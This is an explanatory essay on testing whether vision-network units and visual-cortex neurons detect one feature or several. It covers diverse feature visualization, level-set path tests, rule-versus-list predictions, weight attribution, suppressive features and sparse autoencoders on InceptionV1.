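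*Feature Visualization* revised the description of a supposed dog-head unit, saying that it responds mostly to fur texture. Corrections like this are the safest conclusions to draw from a diverse set of images, because one counterexample is enough to reject a description. If an image without eyes drives the unit strongly, the unit does not need eyes. The article warns that diversity pressure can add unrelated parts, such as eyes, to an image. This could lead someone to include eyes in a description by mistake, but it can't explain a strong response to an image without them. The new description still needs its own evidence, since many descriptions fit a set of images without eyes.

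Unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. It arguably has no single feature, because any description broad enough to cover all three, such as "smooth objects with shiny spots", would also cover many images that probably leave the unit inactive. *Feature Visualization* concludes from such cases that single units are not necessarily the right parts of a network to describe. Before accepting this for a given unit, one should cover each object with gray and measure the activation again, to rule out that the diversity term put a car next to a cat in an image where only the cat matters.

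Unit 9 of mixed5a, which responds to several kinds of balls, is harder to interpret. A soccer ball's patches, a golf ball's dimples and a tennis ball's seam have little in common apart from a round outline. A plain sphere should activate the unit if it responds to that outline. If the sphere doesn't activate it, the unit may combine several surface patterns that people happen to group together as balls.

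### Changing one strong image into another

If two images show versions of the same feature, we should be able to change one gradually into the other while the unit stays active. For example, a complex cell stays active as the stripes in its image slide. If the images show unrelated features, the activation should drop along the way.

The mathematics of this test uses level sets. A level set contains all the images that give a unit the same activation c:

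Ω_c = {I : f(I) = c},

where f(I) is the unit's activation for image I. It works like a contour line on a map where height stands for activation. For the test, the ground above the contour matters more than the contour itself. Take a simple cell and vary only the phase. Its activation is exactly 90% of the maximum at two phases, 26° to either side of the best one, so the level set is two separate points. But one can slide from one to the other without falling below 90%. The useful question is therefore whether a path connects two images through images with f(I) ≥ c.

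Some model units illustrate how much we can conclude from such a path. Let a and b be the contrasts of two patterns in an image. The patterns are perpendicular in pixel space and the image's norm is fixed, so a² + b² can't exceed 1. For each unit, the table gives the lowest activation along the best possible path between two images that strongly activate it.

| Unit | The two images | Lowest activation on the best path | Sensible description |
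|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cell: a² + b² | Stripes a quarter of a period apart | 100% | One feature, at any phase |
| Larger of two unrelated patterns: max(a, b) | A ring and a grid | 71% | Two features |
| Two unrelated patterns, squared and added: a² + b² | A ring and a grid | 100% | Two features |
| One filter's output, ignoring its sign | A light bar and a dark bar in the same place | 0% | One feature, light or dark |

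For the unit that takes the larger of two patterns, every path from the ring to the grid passes through an image where a equals b. At a fixed norm, neither a nor b can exceed 0.71 in that image, so a 90% threshold puts the ring and the grid in separate regions. A path that stays at full activation rules out this kind of unit, which is why a connected set is evidence for a single feature.

Steady activation does not prove that a unit detects one varying feature. The third unit has the same formula as the complex cell, so its activation is just as steady, even though a ring and a grid are unrelated. The two units differ in the images along the path. Halfway between two phases is another ordinary striped patch, while halfway between the ring and the grid is a faint ring laid over a faint grid. The test therefore needs to include the intermediate images as well as their activations.

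The limit on contrast also matters. If the norm can rise by 41%, one can fade in the grid while keeping the ring at full strength, then fade out the ring. The max(a, b) unit stays at 100% throughout, so its two features look connected.

A gap doesn't prove there are two features either. The filter's output passes through zero on every path from a light bar to a dark bar in the same place, so the unit in the last row stops responding somewhere along the way, but "a bar here, light or dark" is still a reasonable description of what the unit detects.

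For a real unit, one could build a chain of perhaps 20 images between two members of its diverse set, starting with rescaled blends of the two. A search would then adjust the whole chain to raise its weakest activation while keeping neighboring images similar. If every image in the final chain activates the unit strongly, that is good evidence that a path exists, and a finer chain can check the gaps between images. If the search fails, a path may still exist.

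### Level sets in monkeys and in a ResNet-50

*On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) applied these ideas to neurons and network units, using an image generator controlled by a code of 4,096 numbers. A level set in a d-dimensional space usually has d − 1 dimensions, so the images that produce the same response in a unit usually form a 4,095-dimensional set. Some invariance is therefore unavoidable, and finding two different images that activate a unit equally reveals little on its own.

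Wang and Ponce mapped how 90 recording sites in monkeys each responded across a two-dimensional sheet of generated images. One neuron in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a fairly late visual area, is a very clear case of one feature with one varying property. It preferred a reddish round object. The images that drew 80% of its maximum response formed a loop around the peak, and along this loop the object kept its shape while its color went through the full circle of hues.

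Most contours were less tidy, and the researchers often could not easily name what changed along them. They suggest that when a neuron responds to several features together, one feature can fade while another maintains the response. If changes are often hard to name even around a single peak, then failing to name the variation in a diverse set is weak evidence that the unit is polysemantic.

They then studied 60 units in each of six layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. After finding a strong image I* for a unit, they searched for codes z that minimize

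|f(G(z)) − c| + β · D(G(z), I*),

where G turns a code into an image and D is a measure of perceptual distance. When β is negative, the search looks for images with activation c that differ as much as possible from I*. Some searches started at I* and others at random codes. The random starts ended farther from I* in every layer, by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 in two middle layers and more in late ones. Wang and Ponce conclude that level sets generally consist of separate pieces, and that ridges connect the peaks better in middle layers than in late ones.

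The conclusion assumes that a search can reach every image connected to its starting point. A search that got stuck near I* would produce the same numbers as a real gap. Two images could also be connected through images that the generator can't produce. The results therefore don't establish that any particular unit has separate peaks. Some of the difference between layers could also arise because the search is harder in some layers than in others.

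For a single activation peak, the researchers took images that produced the same activation and compared the farthest from the peak with the nearest. In the second-to-last layer, the farthest was on average only 1.77 times as far away as the nearest, so activation fell at fairly similar rates in all directions. The ratio was much larger in middle layers, where some changes hardly affected the unit and others affected it strongly. Diverse sets of images should be most informative for units like these, since a unit that is equally sensitive in all directions has no particular invariance to find.

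### One rule or a list

Another way to separate the readings is to write down a rule for what activates the unit and use it to predict the unit's response to new images. The rule has to do better than a list, because a long enough list fits any set of images. The list "cats, foxes or cars", for example, will also correctly predict that a new photograph of a cat activates the unit in mixed4e.

The informative test images are therefore those for which the rule and the list predict different responses. For the ball unit, the rule might be "a round object with a repeating surface pattern", and the list would be soccer, golf and tennis balls. A sea urchin shell or a mirror ball fits the rule but is not on the list. The rule also predicts that golf-ball dimples on a flat sheet should activate the unit less. The spoon that activated the fur-texture unit is evidence of this kind, because a list of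 dogs would not include a spoon.

The test that Lad and colleagues ran on verbal descriptions of neurons comes closest to this, but it scores only the best generated image, so a description that lists several alternatives can pass as easily as one that gives a single rule. Distinguishing these two kinds of description would require generating images from only the shared part of the description.

### Tracing the images back through the weights

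If a unit combines unrelated features, they might reach it through different connections. For each image i, one can multiply the activation of every input k by its weight,

cᵢₖ = wₖ · aᵢₖ,

and see which inputs supply most of the total. Nobody seems to have done this for the images of a diverse set, though it takes only one pass through the network for each image.

Separate inputs don't prove that a unit is polysemantic, because a complex cell also receives variants of its one feature through different inputs. In the pool of four rectified filters, stripes at phase 0° arrive entirely through one filter and stripes at 180° entirely through another, so counting shared inputs would make the unit look polysemantic. Adding stripes at intermediate phases corrects this, because their inputs overlap. At 45°, the filters for 0° and 90° contribute equally, and similar overlaps connect all four filters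 across the full circle of phases.

The relationship between the inputs is more informative than whether they overlap. Filters with the same orientation and staggered phases suggest one feature with an invariance, while a group of fur channels and a group of car-window channels suggest two features. Overlap can also mislead, because cats and cars can both activate the unit through a single polysemantic input channel.

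### Neurons that respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge

The same puzzle arises with visual neurons. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, published in *Nature Neuroscience*, Wang and Ponce (2026) report that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images that are barely related in meaning, or not related at all. One neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The neuron may represent unrelated things, or the pictures may share some small part that people overlook when they see whole objects.

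To find out, they ran two searches at once for each recording site in macaques, both guided by the site's firing rate. One search used a generator that makes texture-like images, and the other used one that makes realistic objects. At one site, the texture search produced a brown curved surface and the object search produced a bird on grass. The two images evoked similar firing rates, and the curve of the bird's neck resembled the curved surface.

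For 84 pairs of images, Wang and Ponce estimated which region of each image best explained the site's responses. The maps from the two searches had a median correlation of 0.13 within the same site and 0.004 across different sites. The images were also slightly more similar within sites (0.414) than across sites (0.397), on a scale where 1 is identical. Wang and Ponce take this as evidence that the neurons respond to shared local parts.

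The evidence supports some sharing on average, but the differences are small. It is also consistent with many neurons having one local feature and others having several. The researchers acknowledge that unrelated features may share a neuron at some moments of its response. Some recordings also combined several nearby neurons, so two features at one site could belong to two neurons.

Searching with two very different image generators would also be a useful check for network units. If a texture and a whole object both activate a unit strongly, researchers can cut out the part the two images seem to share and test it alone. The choice of generator matters most for early areas. In the primary visual cortex, all ten searches with the texture generator raised the firing rate significantly, but none of the ten with the object generator did. A generator that favors objects could therefore make an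 early network unit look hard to activate or describe.

### What counts as one feature

These tests can narrow the disagreement, but part of it is over what counts as a feature. A unit that responds to cats and dogs has one feature if "mammal" counts, and two if only species do. This example comes from *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, the study in which GPT-5.4 judges neurons from the 20 images that activate them most. It covers vision transformers and image generators, so its results don't carry over directly to early convolutional layers, but its instructions for judging neurons are one way to settle borderline cases.

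The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each image and a map of where the neuron was active, and told it to concentrate on the active regions. A neuron counts as having one feature if it consistently responds to the same simpler property, such as stripes, curved edges or glossy surfaces, even if the objects differ. The feature does not need a convenient name. GPT-5.4 then answers yes or no to whether the neuron has one feature, and either describes the feature or explains why there isn't one.

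These rules resolve most doubts in favor of a single feature. Under them, the fur unit clearly counts as detecting a single feature, and the ball unit probably does. The unit for cats, foxes and cars could also count if the maps highlighted a similar curve in every image.

The judge predicted responses to new images with 79% accuracy, but that doesn't test these yes-or-no verdicts, because a description like "cats or cars" could predict a neuron's responses just as well. As the number of images the judge saw rose from 2 to 50, it found fewer neurons with a single feature. With a diverse set, it would probably find even fewer, since the search selects images for their differences.

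### Features that suppress a unit

A diverse set also doesn't show which features suppress a unit, as with the mouse neurons that one set of features excites and another suppresses. For example, one unit might respond to curves, and another might respond to curves but be suppressed by fine stripes. Both can produce the same six images of curves. The second unit's images will never contain fine stripes, but their absence is easy to overlook in six images.

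*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* studied such suppression mainly in the macaque areas V1 and V4. Many neurons there fire at a moderate rate even when the animal sees a gray screen, so their activity can go down as well as up. The researchers used digital twins to search for the images that activate each neuron most and least. Each neuron's least activating images resembled one another about as much as its most activating images did, which suggests that specific features suppress these neurons.

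They then described each of 200,000 photographs by its similarity to a neuron's most activating image and its similarity to the least activating one. These two similarities explained 23% of the variance in predicted responses for V4 neurons that respond to many images in a graded way, and 13% for neurons that respond strongly to only a few images. With randomly chosen reference images, the figures fell to 4% and 2%. Replacing only the least activating image with a random one made the predictions worse for the graded neurons but hardly changed them for the selective ones.

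So the strongest images aren't enough to describe many of these neurons. Adding the weakest images helps, but the two sets together still leave most of the variance unexplained. Some of the unexplained variance may be due to the similarity measure, which captures colors and textures better than the simple patterns that matter in V1. The researchers also found no consistent relation between what excites a neuron and what suppresses it, so a diverse set of images that excite the neuron can't be used to work out the feature that suppresses it.

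Rectification in an image classifier sets negative values to zero, so a unit's output doesn't show how strongly an image suppresses it. To study suppression, one can search for images that minimize the unit's value before rectification. For a unit that takes a weighted sum of pixels, the result is the image that most activates it, with light and dark swapped. For later units, the result may show features that the most activating image doesn't. Another method starts with an image that strongly activates the unit and looks for the smallest addition that reduces its output to zero.

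### Describing directions instead of units

If many units mix features, it may be better to describe combinations of channels than single units. The activations of all the channels at one position form a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one axis per channel. A unit corresponds to one axis, but a feature could correspond to any direction in this space, that is, to a particular combination of channels. A layer can then represent more features than it has channels, although the features interfere with each other somewhat. Researchers call this superposition, and it would explain why some units respond to unrelated things.

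Some directions are more meaningful than others, and the meaningful ones are hard to find. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for them with sparse autoencoders in the same five early layers that Olah and colleagues had sorted by hand. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations x as

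x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a learned direction, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalizes the total activity of the features, so each input has to make do with a few of them. The number of features was two to eight times the number of channels, depending on the layer.

The autoencoder split several units into simpler features. Unit 44 of the second layer, which Olah and colleagues had been unable to classify, contributed to features for brightness gradients at various angles, color contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Unit 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder separated a general boundary feature from one specific to fur. The autoencoder also found curve detectors for orientations that no single unit covers. Gorton confirmed these detectors with artificial curves of many orientations and radii, which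 makes them the best-supported result in the paper.

Unit 359 of mixed3b is the clearest test of whether a unit has one feature or several. It responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. When Gorton trained new autoencoders with a stronger penalty, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This fits her earlier suspicion that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder. But a stronger penalty favors descriptions with one active feature per curve whether or not the rest of the network treats the curves separately.

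The same preference could split a genuine invariance. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds equally to all phases and four others that each respond most to a different phase. The layer's activations change with phase because of those four, so a large enough autoencoder could learn a separate feature for each phase. All of these features would include the phase-invariant unit, which would appear to have been split into four even though its response never changed. A split is therefore a reason to check a unit for several features, and the tests on paths and rules still apply.

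Gorton presents the work as a very early report based on examples. InceptionV1 divides each layer into parallel branches, and in mixed3a and mixed3b she studied only one branch of each, assuming that a feature stays within one branch. Her later experiments on all of mixed3b showed that many features spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the branch she had studied, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and reports features that extend over more than one layer, so even a complete layer may be too small a unit for describing them.

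Diverse visualization can be applied to directions almost unchanged, by replacing the unit's activation h(x) with the feature's activity fᵢ(x) in the search. For unit 359, this would produce one diverse set of images for each single-curve feature and one for the unit itself. If each feature's images showed one curve with varying color and width, and the unit's images fell into two groups matching the two features' sets, the case for two features would no longer depend only on the autoencoder's penalty.
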